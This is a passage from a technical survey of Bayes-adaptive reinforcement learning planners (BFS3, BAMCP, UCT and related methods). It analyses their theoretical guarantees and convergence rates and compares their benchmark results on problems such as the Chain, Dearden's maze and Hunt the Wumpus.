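Grill and colleagues give a condition on the gaps between action values, with no reference to beliefs. Their planner, TrailBlazer, samples next states as sparse sampling does, but it stops refining its estimate of an action's value once it can rule the action out, and it estimates each value only as precisely as the level above can use. It needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, the same as for estimating a simple average, if the best action in each state along nearly optimal policies beats the next best by a fixed margin. The same bound holds if near-ties are rare enough that the probability of reaching a node with a margin of $\Delta$ is at most $\Delta^2$. The theorem covers any MDP with a simulator, including a BAMDP, which the planner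 can simulate by drawing a model from the posterior and then a next state from that model. But a learning agent often faces near-ties, since at some point it has to decide whether one more experiment is worthwhile. In the two-step example, the margin at the first step is 1/120.

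## What can Monte Carlo tree search guarantee?

Sparse sampling samples evenly across a tree that is far too large. Monte Carlo tree search grows the tree one simulated trajectory at a time, using the results so far to choose the next one. Two planners, BFS3 and BAMCP (Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning), apply this method to hyper-states. The theorem for BFS3 is about bad steps in the real environment, while the theorem for BAMCP describes what happens as the number of simulations grows.

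### BFS3: search with upper and lower bounds

BFS3 is the Bayesian version of forward search sparse sampling (FSSS), a planner for known MDPs that Walsh, Goschin and Littman published in 2010. FSSS explores the same tree as sparse sampling, with $C$ sampled next states for every action, but it keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each node. A trajectory, also called a rollout, starts at the root and repeats these steps down to a fixed depth $d$:

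1. If the node is new, draw $C$ next states for every action and give each unvisited one the highest and lowest possible values as its bounds.
2. Take the action with the highest upper bound.
3. Among the next states drawn for that action, move to the one with the largest gap between its bounds, multiplied by the number of times it came up in the $C$ draws.

The planner then recomputes the bounds of all visited nodes with the Bellman equation, from the bottom up. In the third step, the planner sends the trajectory to the next state that contributes most to the uncertainty about the action. An action gets no further trajectories once its upper bound falls below another action's lower bound.

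The table traces FSSS on the two-step example, with the safe reward raised from 0.55 to 0.56 so that playing safe is slightly better than exploring (1.120 versus 1.113). An unvisited hyper-state with one step left has bounds of 0 and 1. $C$ is large enough for the draws to match the true proportions.

| Trajectory | Path | Upper bound, safe first | Upper bound, risky first | Higher upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
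| 1 | Safe | 1.120 | 1.500 | Risky |
| 2 | Risky, paid | 1.120 | 1.333 | Risky |
| 3 | Risky, unpaid | 1.120 | 1.113 | Safe |

An agent that stops after one or two trajectories takes the risk in the real environment, because its search has not yet ruled it out. With a third trajectory, it plays safe. In BFS3, less computation makes the upper bounds looser, so the agent tries more actions in the real environment that it could have rejected in simulation. In Asmuth and Littman's version of Hunt the Wumpus, raising the number of trajectories per step from 500 to 5,000 increased the average reward from 0.267 to 0.499.

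FSSS chooses the same action as sparse sampling after at most $(AC)^d$ trajectories, and it usually needs far fewer. In the worst case, however, its bound is no better than that of sparse sampling. Grill and colleagues point out that this bound is not polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ even with only one action, where plain averaging needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples.

BFS3 runs FSSS on hyper-states. To get a next state, BFS3 draws a model from the posterior at the current hyper-state, draws the next state from that model, discards the model and adds the transition to the history. The next states therefore follow the posterior mean, as the BAMDP requires, and the method works for any prior from which the agent can sample. However, BFS3 needs a new posterior at every node. For each real decision, it draws $C$ next hyper-states for every action and runs $t$ trajectories from each, which takes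 up to $tdA^2C^2$ model draws. With two actions, $C=5$, $d=15$ and $t=1{,}000$, this is up to 1.5 million draws.

### The theorem for BFS3

The theorem has two conditions. First, with the chosen $t$ and $C$, FSSS must with high probability estimate values accurately when it plans in the true MDP. Second, after $B$ observations of a state-action pair, the posterior's next-state distribution for that pair must with high probability be close to the true distribution. If both hold, BFS3 is with high probability near Bayes-optimal on all but polynomially many real steps.

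In their proof sketch, Asmuth and Littman apply the three conditions of Strehl and colleagues to the BAMDP. The agent makes at most $BSA$ discoveries, because it ignores further data about known pairs. If every pair in a subtree is known, the two conditions imply that the search there is accurate. If the estimate for a subtree is inaccurate, the subtree contains an unknown pair. Asmuth and Littman assume that such an estimate is too high, because the search starts from upper bounds and lowers them. The agent then either earns the predicted reward or learns something.

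The guarantee depends mostly on the first condition. In the worst case, a combination lock with only one rewarding sequence of actions, $t$ has to be $A^d$. For two actions and the 59 levels that a discount factor of 0.95 requires, that is about $6\times10^{17}$ trajectories. $C$ also has to be large enough to make all of the roughly $tdA$ sampled distributions accurate at once. Asmuth and Littman assume instead that small values of $t$ and $C$ suffice, a premise they call "theoretically dubious but practically reasonable". They argue that many environments are deterministic apart from a little noise, so a few draws are enough to identify the most likely next state.

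This premise concerns the true MDP, but the search runs in the BAMDP, where outcomes are uncertain even if the true environment is deterministic. Suppose the agent in the two-step example instead keeps choosing forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, and its prior gives equal probability to the risky action always paying and never paying. In either true MDP, one draw per action shows what will happen, so $C=1$ satisfies the first condition. One observation of the risky action shows which MDP is the true one, so $B=1$ satisfies the second.

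Trying the risky action once is worth 7.475, and playing safe forever is worth 5.5. With $C=1$, however, BFS3 simulates only one outcome of the risky action. If that outcome is "unpaid", the search values the action at 4.95 and BFS3 plays safe. BFS3 also stores its choice for each hyper-state and never plans there again. Because playing safe yields no evidence, one unlucky draw in the state "start" and another in the state "safe" make the agent play safe forever. This happens with probability 1/4.

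Both conditions of the theorem hold in this example, yet the number of bad steps has no limit. The sketch leaves out that the bounds are optimistic only relative to the sampled tree. Although too few trajectories make a value too high, too few draws can make it too low. The theorem therefore needs a $C$ that is large enough for the BAMDP. Here, postponing the experiment by one step loses only 0.20 in value, and reducing the standard error of the risky action's value to 0.20 takes about 160 draws.

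Asmuth's doctoral thesis of 2013 gives an explicit bound on the expected number of bad steps, under assumptions about the accuracy of the posterior and the optimism of the search. Its numerator is

$$BSA\,(S+1)^d.$$

The factor $BSA$ is the number of possible discoveries, and $(S+1)^d$ is an upper bound on $S^d$, the number of state sequences of length $d$. For the Chain (five states, two actions) with $B=10$, the numerator is about $5\times10^{13}$ at depth 15 and $8\times10^{47}$ at depth 59. The required depth grows in proportion to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the expression is exponential in the horizon. It is polynomial in the sense of the PAC-BAMDP definition only if one treats the depth as a constant.

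### BAMCP: one model per simulation

Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, replaced the bounds with averages. Their planner, BAMCP, uses a tree search called UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), which Kocsis and Szepesvári introduced in 2006. UCT treats every node as a separate bandit problem. Let $n_h$ be the number of simulations that have visited the node with history $h$, let $n_{h,a}$ be the number that took action $a$ there, and let $Q(h,a)$ be the average return of those $n_{h,a}$ simulations. UCT then takes the action that maximises

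$$Q(h,a)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n_h}{n_{h,a}}},$$

where $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried at this node. It affects only simulated choices, unlike the bonuses of BEB or VBRB, which change what the agent does in reality.

Each simulation has four stages:

1. Draw one transition model from the agent's current posterior.
2. Move down the tree, choosing actions by the UCT rule and next states from the drawn model, until the simulation reaches a hyper-state that is not yet in the tree.
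3. Add that hyper-state to the tree and continue with a simple default policy, the rollout policy, until later rewards are negligible.
4. Update the average $Q$ of every action taken inside the tree with the return that followed it.

When planning time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest $Q$ at the root, observes the result, updates its real posterior and plans again.

BAMCP makes use of a successful simulation sooner than BFS3 does. In a maze whose only reward is at the exit, $k$ steps away, BFS3's upper bounds remain too high until the tree is complete down to depth $k$, even if one trajectory has already found the exit. In BAMCP, a single successful simulation immediately raises the averages along its path, and later simulations tend to follow it. But the averages also include simulations in which UCT tried bad actions, so they underestimate an action's value until the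 search settles on good continuations.

BAMCP's leaf heuristic is its rollout policy, and if that policy is purely random, the first estimates can favour the wrong action. In the two-step example, a random second choice makes the risky first action worth 1.025 and the safe one 1.075. The search can prefer the risky action only after it has added the second-step nodes to the tree and learned to repeat the risk after a success and stop after a failure. Guez and colleagues use a better-informed policy, which follows action values half the time and acts randomly the other half. Q-learning, which needs no model, estimates these values from the agent's real experience. At $\gamma=0.95$, with rewards up to 1 and a precision of 0.01, a simulation is 90 steps long, so early in the search most of its return comes from the rollout policy.

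### Why one model is enough

Applying UCT directly to the BAMDP would require computing the posterior at every node, as BFS3 does. BAMCP computes it only at the root, where it samples a model for each simulation and uses that model throughout. Silver and Veness introduced this technique, called root sampling, in 2010 for POMCP, a planner for problems in which the agent cannot observe the full state.

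It may seem that a simulation with a fixed model cannot represent an agent that learns. The explanation is that different nodes receive different selections of models. Let $w_h(M)$ be the probability that a simulation uses model $M$, given that it has reached history $h$. At the root, $w_h$ is the posterior, because BAMCP draws the model from it. Suppose that $w_h$ is the correct posterior at some later history $h$, which ends in state $s$. The UCT rule chooses the action from averages and counts left by earlier simulations. The choice of $a$ therefore contains no information about the model in the current simulation. A simulation with model $M$ then reaches $s'$ with probability $P_M(s'|s,a)$, which gives

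$$w_{has'}(M)=\frac{w_h(M)\,P_M(s'|s,a)}{\int w_h(M')\,P_{M'}(s'|s,a)\,dM'}.$$

This is Bayes' rule, so $w_{has'}$ is the correct posterior after the new transition, and by induction the same holds at every node. The denominator is the overall probability of reaching $s'$, which equals the posterior mean and is therefore the transition probability of the BAMDP. Simulations with root sampling thus have the same distribution as simulations that update the posterior at every step.

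In the two-step example, each simulation draws $p$ uniformly from $[0,1]$. Of 6,000 simulations that take the risky action first, about 3,000 reach "paid". Simulations with a higher $p$ reach it more often, so the density of $p$ among those 3,000 is $2p$, a Dirichlet distribution with counts (2, 1) and mean 2/3. This is exactly the updated belief, although each simulation keeps the same $p$ throughout. If all 3,000 take the risky action again, about 2,000 are paid again.

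The proof fails if the choice of action inside the tree depends on the drawn model. Suppose simulations took the risky action only when their $p$ was above 0.55. Those that reached "paid" would then have an average $p$ of 0.797 instead of 0.667, and the search would overvalue taking the risky action again. Bayesian sparse sampling chooses actions by solving a sampled model, but it avoids this error because it draws that model separately and samples next states from the updated belief.

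Lazy sampling reduces the computation needed to draw a model. A simulation visits few state-action pairs, so BAMCP draws a pair's transition probabilities only when the simulation first needs them. On a maze with 264 states, this made the planner 35 times faster. The simulation has to reuse the values it has drawn. If it drew a new $p$ from the root posterior for the second try, a success on the first try would not make success on the second more likely, the risky first action would be worth 1.05, and there would be no reason to explore. If the prior links different pairs, each new draw also has to be conditioned on the earlier ones.

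These savings made it possible to search with priors for which updating the belief at every node takes too long. BAMCP is still used, for example as the basis for the planner in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026).

### What the convergence theorem promises

A simulation in BAMCP stops at the depth $d$ where $\gamma^d R_{\max}$ falls below a chosen precision $\varepsilon$, so the rewards it leaves out are worth at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Guez and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that, for a suitable exploration constant $c$ (for example, any $c > R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$), the value at the root converges in probability to a value within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the Bayes-optimal one. After $n$ simulations, the bias of the root value, meaning its average error, is of order $\ln n/n$. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$,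 the permanent error is at most 0.2, and the largest possible value is 20.

The proof is a few lines long. The BAMDP is an MDP, so Kocsis and Szepesvári's analysis of UCT applies to it, and root sampling doesn't change the distribution of the simulations. The proof therefore depends on their analysis, which contains a gap.

The search still converges, and a simpler argument proves it. Its depth is fixed, so with finitely many states and actions the tree is finite. The logarithm in the bonus grows without limit, so the search tries every action infinitely often at every node it can reach. At the lowest level, the average return of each action therefore converges to its true mean. Once the averages at a node are close to their limits, an action that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ is chosen only while its bonus is about $\Delta$ or more. This holds for about $c^2\ln n_h/\Delta^2$ visits,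 a share of all visits that shrinks to zero. The node's average therefore converges to the value of the best action, and the same argument applies at each level up to the root.

This argument holds for every positive $c$, including the $c=3$ that Guez and colleagues used in all their main experiments. With $\gamma=0.95$ and rewards of at least 1, the condition in their theorem would require a $c$ above 20. But the argument gives no convergence rate, because it doesn't bound how long the averages take to settle.

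### The disputed rate

Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, explain why Kocsis and Szepesvári's original proof of the rate is incomplete. The proof needs large deviations of the total loss at each node from its average to be exponentially unlikely. Kocsis and Szepesvári derived this from a lemma that requires a form of independence the returns at an inner node do not have, because choices further down the tree depend on earlier simulations. This exponential bound is unlikely to hold anyway. Audibert, Munos and Szepesvári showed in 2009 that, even for a single slot-machine problem with fixed odds, the probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size.

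Shah and colleagues therefore replace the logarithm with a power. Their bonus is proportional to $n_h^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_{h,a}}$, and for a search of depth $H$ whose leaf values are wrong by at most $\varepsilon_0$ they prove that

$$\big|\mathbb{E}[\hat V_n]-V^*\big|\;\le\;\gamma^H\varepsilon_0+O\big(n^{-1/2}\big).$$

The rate is slower because the bonus is larger. An action that is worse by $\Delta$ now gets about $\sqrt{n_h}/\Delta^2$ visits instead of $\ln n_h/\Delta^2$, so its share of the visits, and the bias it causes, falls only as $1/\sqrt{n_h}$. After 10,000 simulations, $1/\sqrt n$ is 0.01 and $\ln n/n$ is 0.0009.

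This difference matters less for a single decision, because the agent acts on one search and the faster rate would describe the average over many. The root value from one search also has random error, which falls as $1/\sqrt n$ for either bonus. In the two-step example, the standard error after 10,000 simulations is about 0.0065, already seven times larger than $\ln n/n$.

The constants in the repaired theorem are a more serious problem. To keep the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, one of the parameters has to grow about fourfold with each additional level, which doubles the bonus at the lowest level. For a tree of depth ten and payoffs between $-R$ and $R$, the standard bound on sampling error gives a bonus of about $950R\,n_h^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_{h,a}}$ at that level. This bonus exceeds the largest possible payoff until the node has had nearly $10^{12}$ visits, so any realistic search with these constants would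 try the lowest-level actions equally often.

The 2019 theorem also assumes deterministic transitions, which rules out nearly every BAMDP. *Polynomial Regret Concentration of UCB for Non-Deterministic State Transitions* (Cömer, Blüml et al., 2025) extends it to random transitions with fixed probabilities. This covers BAMDPs, whose transition probabilities are posterior means that are fixed at each hyper-state. The proof separates the choice of action from the random transition that follows, and shows that averaging over next states preserves the concentration property that the next level needs.

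They assume that one action is strictly best, and their constants depend on its margin over the next best. A user who could estimate this margin could calculate how many simulations ensure a near-optimal decision with a given probability. But finding the margin requires solving the problem. The margin can also be very small. In the two-step example, it is 1/120 when the safe reward is 0.55 and zero when the safe reward is 5/9. An agent that is deciding whether to stop experimenting will often face margins this small.

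Kong and Indelman (2026), in *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning*, come closest to covering BAMCP. They study problems with a hidden state, and an unknown transition model is a hidden state that never changes, so BAMCP is a form of POMCP. They note that POMCP previously had only asymptotic guarantees. Their Corrected-POMCP keeps root sampling, uses the polynomial bonus, and has a root value $\hat V_n$ that satisfies, for every $n\ge1$ and $z\ge1$,

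$$\Pr\big(|\hat V_n-V^*|\ge n^{\eta-1}z\big)\le 2\beta z^{-\xi}$$

for constants $\beta>1$, $\xi>0$ and $\eta$ between 1/2 and 1. One assumption is that every observation that can occur has at least some minimum probability. A flat Dirichlet prior satisfies this at a fixed search depth. On the Chain, for example, if the agent has tried a pair 100 times, no next state has a probability below 1/120 within a 15-step search. The constants again depend on the depth and on the margin between the best actions.

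*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (2026) and *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) replace the plain average at each node with a power mean, which lies between the average and the maximum, and similarly prove convergence for suitable parameters. None of these results restores the $\ln n/n$ rate for the logarithmic bonus that BAMCP uses.

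*On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation* (Chang, 2024) recovers that rate without a search tree. Its method treats each complete policy as one arm of a single bandit problem, so the standard bandit analysis applies and the error is of order $\ln n/n$. But the method must try every policy at least once. The two-step example has six policies, while three steps on the Chain allow $2^{31}$, about two billion, because a policy must choose an action for each of 31 possible histories.

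### How long convergence can take

An asymptotic rate also does not bound how long the search takes to reach it. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2014; first presented in 2007) describes a problem where UCT needs an extremely large number of simulations. The agent can stop or continue at each of $D$ steps. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of $1-1/D$, and each later stop gives $1/D$ less. Continuing to the end gives 1, the highest reward. Until a simulation reaches the end, going further has always produced a lower reward than stopping early, so the search concentrates on stopping early.

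Suppose the search has just reached the end for the first time, and let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that continued at least $d$ times. At each step, the bonus for continuing must have been large enough to make up for a reward at least $1/D$ lower. For the logarithmic bonus, with $c=\sqrt2$, this requires

$$m_{d-1}\ge\exp\!\left(\frac{m_d}{2D^2}\right),$$

and for a bonus of $n_h^{1/4}/\sqrt{n_{h,a}}$ it requires $m_{d-1}\ge(m_d/D^2)^2$. Near the end of the chain the counts only double from one level to the next. Once they are large enough, they grow as a tower of exponentials in the first case and doubly exponentially in the second.

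The original calculation started the recursion from a node with two visits, where these inequalities make the numbers shrink instead of grow. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects this by applying the doubling first. For $D=16$ and the logarithmic bonus, the corrected recursion gives at least $8\times10^{13}$ simulations, while the full binary tree has 65,536 leaves. For $D=32$ and the polynomial bonus, it gives $2^{1024}$, compared with about $2^{32}$ for an exhaustive search. (The paper gives this figure for $D=25$, but its formula yields it at $D=32$.) The result also covers the search rule used in AlphaGo and its successors.

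The worst case applies to BAMCP, since any known MDP is a BAMDP whose prior puts all its weight on one model. Guez and colleagues acknowledge this and note that UCT still performs very well in many domains. The polynomial bonus repairs the proof, but it avoids the worst-case behaviour only with constants so large that the search becomes nearly uniform. Coquelin and Munos offer two safer methods, one with a bonus that grows exponentially towards the root and one that runs a bandit algorithm directly on the leaves, but the regret bounds of both contain a factor that is exponential in the depth.

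Convergence is also slow in ordinary cases where two actions have nearly equal values. Guez and colleagues compared BAMCP with the exact Bayes-optimal choice between a certain payoff of 0.5 and a gamble with unknown odds, at $\gamma=0.95$. BAMCP approached the right choice as the number of simulations grew, but slowly when the two options were worth nearly the same. With counts (17, 19), the gamble is worth 10.088 and the certain payoff, followed by the best continuation, is worth 10.084. The gamble's first payoff alone has a standard deviation of 0.5, so distinguishing the two values takes well over 10,000 simulations.

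Part of this slowness comes from the bandit rule. UCT balances exploration against collecting reward during the search, but simulated rewards have no value to the agent, and only the final choice at the root matters. Because UCT tries an action that looks worse only about $\ln n$ times, it is slow to correct an early misestimate, and the simple regret (the loss from the chosen action) falls only as a power of $n$. *Monte-Carlo Planning* (Feldman and Domshlak, 2013) describes an alternative, BRUE, that reduces simple regret exponentially. BRUE chooses actions at random down to a certain depth and the actions that look best after that, and it updates only the estimate at the depth where it switches.

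BRUE is an algorithm for known MDPs, so it could plan in a BAMDP, which is itself a known MDP over states and beliefs. Root sampling would remain correct because BRUE's choices don't depend on the drawn model. But BRUE's bound becomes informative only after a number of samples exponential in $H^2$, where $H$ is the horizon. Feldman and Domshlak found that UCT usually does better when time is short.

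### Simulations are not real steps

BAMCP's theorem covers the simulations run before a single decision and does not limit the number of bad steps in the real environment. The agent plans afresh at every step, and with any fixed simulation budget, each decision has some probability of being wrong. If that probability stays at 1 percent, the agent makes about 10,000 bad decisions in a million steps and keeps making them, which the PAC-BAMDP definition does not allow.

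BFS3 avoids this problem through the same two features that caused its failure above. It ignores data after $B$ observations of a pair, so its beliefs change at most $BSA$ times, and it stores its choices, so it plans at most once for each combination of belief and physical state. On the Chain with $B=10$, it plans at most $5\times101=505$ times in an infinite run. If each of these decisions is wrong with probability at most $\delta/505$, all of them are right with probability at least $1-\delta$.

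BAMCP could in principle use the same techniques. For a finite number of decisions, the convergence argument guarantees that some finite number of simulations is enough for the agent to satisfy the PAC-BAMDP definition, provided that $B$ is so large that further data would hardly change the agent's plans. The available theorems do not give a usable value for the number of simulations, because it depends on the margins between the best actions at hyper-states that the agent has not yet reached.

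## Do the guarantees predict which planner earns more reward?

The guarantees only weakly predict which planner earns more reward. In a maze with 264 states, BAMCP earned five times as much reward as BEB, although only BEB has a bound on its bad steps in the real environment. On problems drawn from the agent's own prior, a method without any guarantee did as well as every planner that has one. Part of the reason is that the bounds are much larger than the number of steps in the experiments. On the Chain, with a ten-step horizon and $\varepsilon=1$, BEB's theorem allows about ten million bad steps, while the longest run below lasts 20,000, so an agent could act badly at every step of these runs without violating its theorem.

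### Scores on the Chain

On the Chain, the agent starts in the first of five states. Advancing from the last state keeps it there and gives a reward of 10, and returning to the first state gives a reward of 2. The slip probability is 0.2.

The best policy always tries to advance. The agent is then in the last state whenever its previous four moves succeeded, which is 41 percent of the time. In the long run it earns 3.677 per step, which gives the published optimum of 3,677 for 1,000 steps. An agent that starts in the first state earns about 13 less in total, because it cannot collect the large reward in its first four steps.

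The table combines the results of Asmuth and colleagues and Araya-López and colleagues, including scores they took from earlier papers. Araya-López and colleagues use rewards of 1 and 0.2, so the table shows their scores multiplied by ten. "Tied" means that the agent knows everything except one shared slip probability, "Semi" means that each action has its own slip probability, and "Full" means that the agent has a flat Dirichlet prior. Each score is an average over 500 runs, and Asmuth and colleagues give the standard error as 20 to 50.

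| Planner | Who ran it | Tied | Semi | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXPLOIT | Poupart and colleagues | 3,642 | 3,257 | 3,078 |
| EXPLOIT | Araya-López and colleagues | 3,661 | 3,549 | 2,302 |
| BEB, $\beta=1$ | Araya-López and colleagues | 3,659 | 3,625 | 3,430 |
| BEB, $\beta=150$ | Araya-López and colleagues | 3,665 | 2,975 | 1,652 |
| BOLT, $\eta=7$ | Araya-López and colleagues | 3,679 | 3,670 | 2,896 |
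| BOLT, $\eta=150$ | Araya-López and colleagues | 3,666 | 3,583 | 2,787 |
| BOSS, $K=5$, $B=10$ | Asmuth and colleagues | 3,657 | 3,651 | 3,003 |
| BEETLE | Poupart and colleagues | 3,650 | 3,648 | 1,754 |
| R-MAX variant for tied parameters | Asmuth and colleagues | 3,404 | 3,383 | 2,810 |
| Posterior sampling | Strens | – | – | 3,158 |

The prior affects reward more than the choice of planner does. With the tied prior, all the Bayesian planners score within 37 points of each other, a difference within sampling error. The best score with the full prior, 3,430, is lower than any of these. The R-MAX variant, the only non-Bayesian planner in the table, trails in the "Tied" column because it has to estimate the slip probability very accurately.

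With the full prior, BEB is either the best planner or the worst, depending on the choice of bonus. At $\beta=150$ it scores 1,652, barely above the 1,603 earned by an agent that tries to return to the first state at every step. When rewards are scaled to a maximum of 1, BEB's bonus of $150/(1+n)$ for a state-action pair tried $n$ times exceeds every real reward until $n$ reaches about 150. The ten pairs need about 1,500 tries in total, so the run ends before BEB stops exploring. BOLT's reward falls only 4 percent when $\eta$ rises from 7 to 150.

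Araya-López and colleagues conclude that BOLT beats BEB when both use the parameters from their theorems. But 150 is the theoretical value only for BOLT, and they did not run BEB with its theoretical value, $2H^2=45{,}000$. A bonus 300 times larger would probably do no better, so the conclusion is plausible but untested.

The ranking also changes with the problem. In the Marble Maze, a navigation task where the agent knows which groups of states behave alike, BOLT's best score was −0.445, EXPLOIT's was −0.590 and BEB's best was −2.127. In Paint/Polish, where the agent must deliver painted and polished objects without scratches, the best setting of BOLT also beat the best setting of BEB.

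### One baseline with two scores

EXPLOIT has no parameters to tune, yet with the full prior it scores 3,078 in one row of the table and 2,302 in another. The gap is at least ten times the standard error of the difference, so chance cannot explain it. Neither Asmuth and colleagues nor Araya-López and colleagues discuss it.

A likely cause is that EXPLOIT's runs on the Chain tend to end in one of two ways. Returning to the first state gives a reward of 2 almost at once, so an agent that happens to try it early may keep doing it forever. If every run ended either in that behavior, scoring 1,603, or in the best policy, scoring about 3,664, then 34 percent of the runs behind the lower score would have found the best policy, against 72 percent behind the higher one. Small differences in implementation can shift that share, possibly in the starting counts of the Dirichlet prior, how the agent breaks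 ties between equally good actions, or the rewards the program assigns to transitions that are possible under the full prior but never occur in the real Chain.

The discrepancy between the EXPLOIT scores matters because EXPLOIT is the baseline for judging whether exploration increases reward. BOLT (2,896) and BOSS (3,003) score higher than the EXPLOIT of Araya-López and colleagues but lower than that of Poupart and colleagues. BOP's best score, the equivalent of 3,090, is level with the higher EXPLOIT score.

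### A fast-shrinking bonus against a slow one

Kolter and Ng found that BEB, whose bonus is $\beta/(1+n)$, earned more reward on the Chain than the PAC-MDP planner MBIE-EB, whose bonus is $\beta/\sqrt n$. They ran both for 5,000 steps with a six-step planning horizon. They tried a wide range of values for $\beta$ and used the best for each planner, which was 2.5 in both cases.

The difference in exploration bonuses explains the result. After 100 tries of an action, MBIE-EB still adds 0.25 to its reward, more than the 0.2 reward for returning to the first state, while BEB adds 0.025. MBIE-EB therefore keeps testing actions that BEB has stopped trying, and on the Chain those actions are worse. In the example with a payoff probability of 3/4, BEB's stopping early is a permanent mistake, but Kolter and Ng did not find this to be a large concern on the Chain.

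They also ran BEB with the value from its theorem, $2H^2=72$, and report that the theoretical value is typically much larger than the one that works best in practice. Even the tighter $H^2/4$, which is enough for optimism, would be 9. They describe the experiment as an illustration, not a rigorous evaluation. It does support the theory's prediction that a planner aiming at the Bayesian benchmark can explore less and earn more over a few thousand steps.

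### Larger problems with a time limit

Guez and colleagues tested BAMCP on four problems, all with $\gamma=0.95$:

- Double-loop has nine states and two actions, with no randomness. Two loops of five states share the starting state, and one loop pays more than the other. Runs last 1,000 steps.
- The 5×5 and 10×10 grids pay a reward only in the corner opposite the start, and each move has a small chance of failing. Runs last 1,000 and 2,000 steps.
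- Dearden's maze has 264 states and three flags. On reaching a special state, the agent receives one unit of reward for each flag it has collected since its last visit. Runs last 20,000 steps.

Each planner could use at most 0.25 seconds per step on Double-loop, 1 second on the grids and 1.5 seconds in the maze, so a single maze run could take eight hours. The table gives each planner's total reward with its best parameter setting within the limit. The last row is for Bayesian Q-learning, a method by Dearden, Friedman and Russell that keeps beliefs about action values rather than about models and chooses actions by the value of information. Guez and colleagues took its results from Strens's paper, which gives no timing.

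| Planner | Guarantee | Double-loop | 5×5 grid | 10×10 grid | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMCP | Convergence at each decision | 387.6 | 72.9 | 32.7 | 965.2 |
| BFS3 | PAC-BAMDP, under strong conditions | 382.2 | 66 | 10.4 | 240.9 |
| BEB | PAC-BAMDP | 386 | 67.5 | 10 | 184.6 |
| SBOSS | None | 371.5 | 59.3 | 21.8 | 671.3 |
| Bayesian Q-learning with value of information | None known | 326 | – | – | 817.6 |

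BAMCP earned the most reward on every problem, though on Double-loop its lead over BEB is about the size of the margin of error. On the two larger problems, the other planners rank in almost the reverse of the order their guarantees suggest. SBOSS, for which Castro and Precup proved no bound, earned more than twice as much as either planner with a PAC-BAMDP theorem. In the maze, BEB earned no more than ordinary Q-learning with random exploration, which scored 195.2.

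The planners also responded differently to parameter settings and planning time. BEB needed a different bonus in every domain, and more planning time cannot improve its results once it has solved its model. SBOSS got worse as it drew more samples, because its merged model became too optimistic. BFS3 improved with more time, but only with a suitable combination of depth, branching and number of trajectories. For BAMCP, exploration constants of 0.5, 1 and 5 gave results similar to the usual $c=3$.

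None of these constants meets the sufficient condition in BAMCP's convergence theorem. In the maze, where the largest reward is 3, the condition requires a $c$ above 60, which would probably have hurt performance. After 10,000 simulations spread evenly over four actions, the search bonus is about 3.6 with $c=60$ and 0.18 with $c=3$. BAMCP's average reward in the maze corresponds to a discounted value of about 1, so the larger bonus would have outweighed any difference in value between the actions.

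The scoring does not match the theorem either. Bayes-optimality at $\gamma=0.95$ concerns discounted reward, so a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6 percent of its value. Guez and colleagues added up undiscounted reward over thousands of steps to compare their scores with older ones, and expected this to disadvantage BAMCP. BAMCP's win is therefore good evidence that it explores large problems efficiently, but we can infer little from it about how close the planner came to the Bayes-optimal value.

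### Hunt the Wumpus

Hunt the Wumpus, a game with hidden pits and a monster, fits the theory better because the agent's prior is the actual distribution of caves. Each cave is a 4×4 grid, and the agent has one arrow and earns a reward of 1 for killing the monster. Asmuth and Littman ran BFS3 on 1,000 caves for each search budget.

| Planner | Average reward |
|---|---|
| BFS3, 500 trajectories per step | 0.267 |
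| BFS3, 1,000 trajectories per step | 0.358 |
| BFS3, 5,000 trajectories per step | 0.499 |
| VBRB, $\beta_P=0.24$ | 0.508 |

BFS3 improves with computation, as its theory predicts, but Sorg and colleagues' tuned variance bonus (VBRB, last row) did just as well without searching over future beliefs. If each attempt gives a reward of 0 or 1, an average over 1,000 attempts has a standard error of about 0.016, so the difference of 0.009 is within sampling error. VBRB reached this score with a bonus far smaller than its theorem requires. For the cave's 16 squares and $\gamma=0.95$, the theorem's $\beta_P$ would be above 300.

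Asmuth and Littman also varied the prior on Paint/Polish while keeping BFS3 as the planner. With one object to paint, a flat Dirichlet prior and a prior that treats all objects alike are the same. With two objects, the second prior did better. With four, BFS3 found a good policy in about ten trials using the second prior, but found none in a reasonable time using the flat prior.

### Why a fixed test problem is a poor yardstick

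Most of these experiments run every planner on a single hand-picked environment. *Benchmarking for Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Castronovo, Ernst and colleagues, 2016) argues that this choice biases the comparison, because a planner can be the best on one MDP and second best on another with the same prior.

The two-step example shows how serious the bias is. If the true success probability is $p$, the Bayes-optimal agent earns $0.55+0.45p+p^2$ on average, an agent that always plays safe earns 1.10, and an agent that always takes the risk earns $2p$. The Bayes-optimal agent's lead over the safe agent is $(1+p)(p-0.55)$, which is negative when $p$ is below 0.55. Its lead over the risky agent is $(1-p)(0.55-p)$, which is negative when $p$ is between 0.55 and 1. So for any fixed $p$, at least one of the other agents does as well or better. The Bayes-optimal agent earns the most only on average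 over the prior, with 1.108 against 1.10 for the safe agent and 1.00 for the risky one.

A test of Bayes-optimality therefore has to draw many environments from the prior. A planner's average discounted reward over these environments is an unbiased estimate of the quantity that the Bayes-optimal agent maximises. Nobody can compute the Bayes-optimal value, but no planner's true average can exceed it, so the highest average in such a test is a lower bound on it, apart from sampling error.

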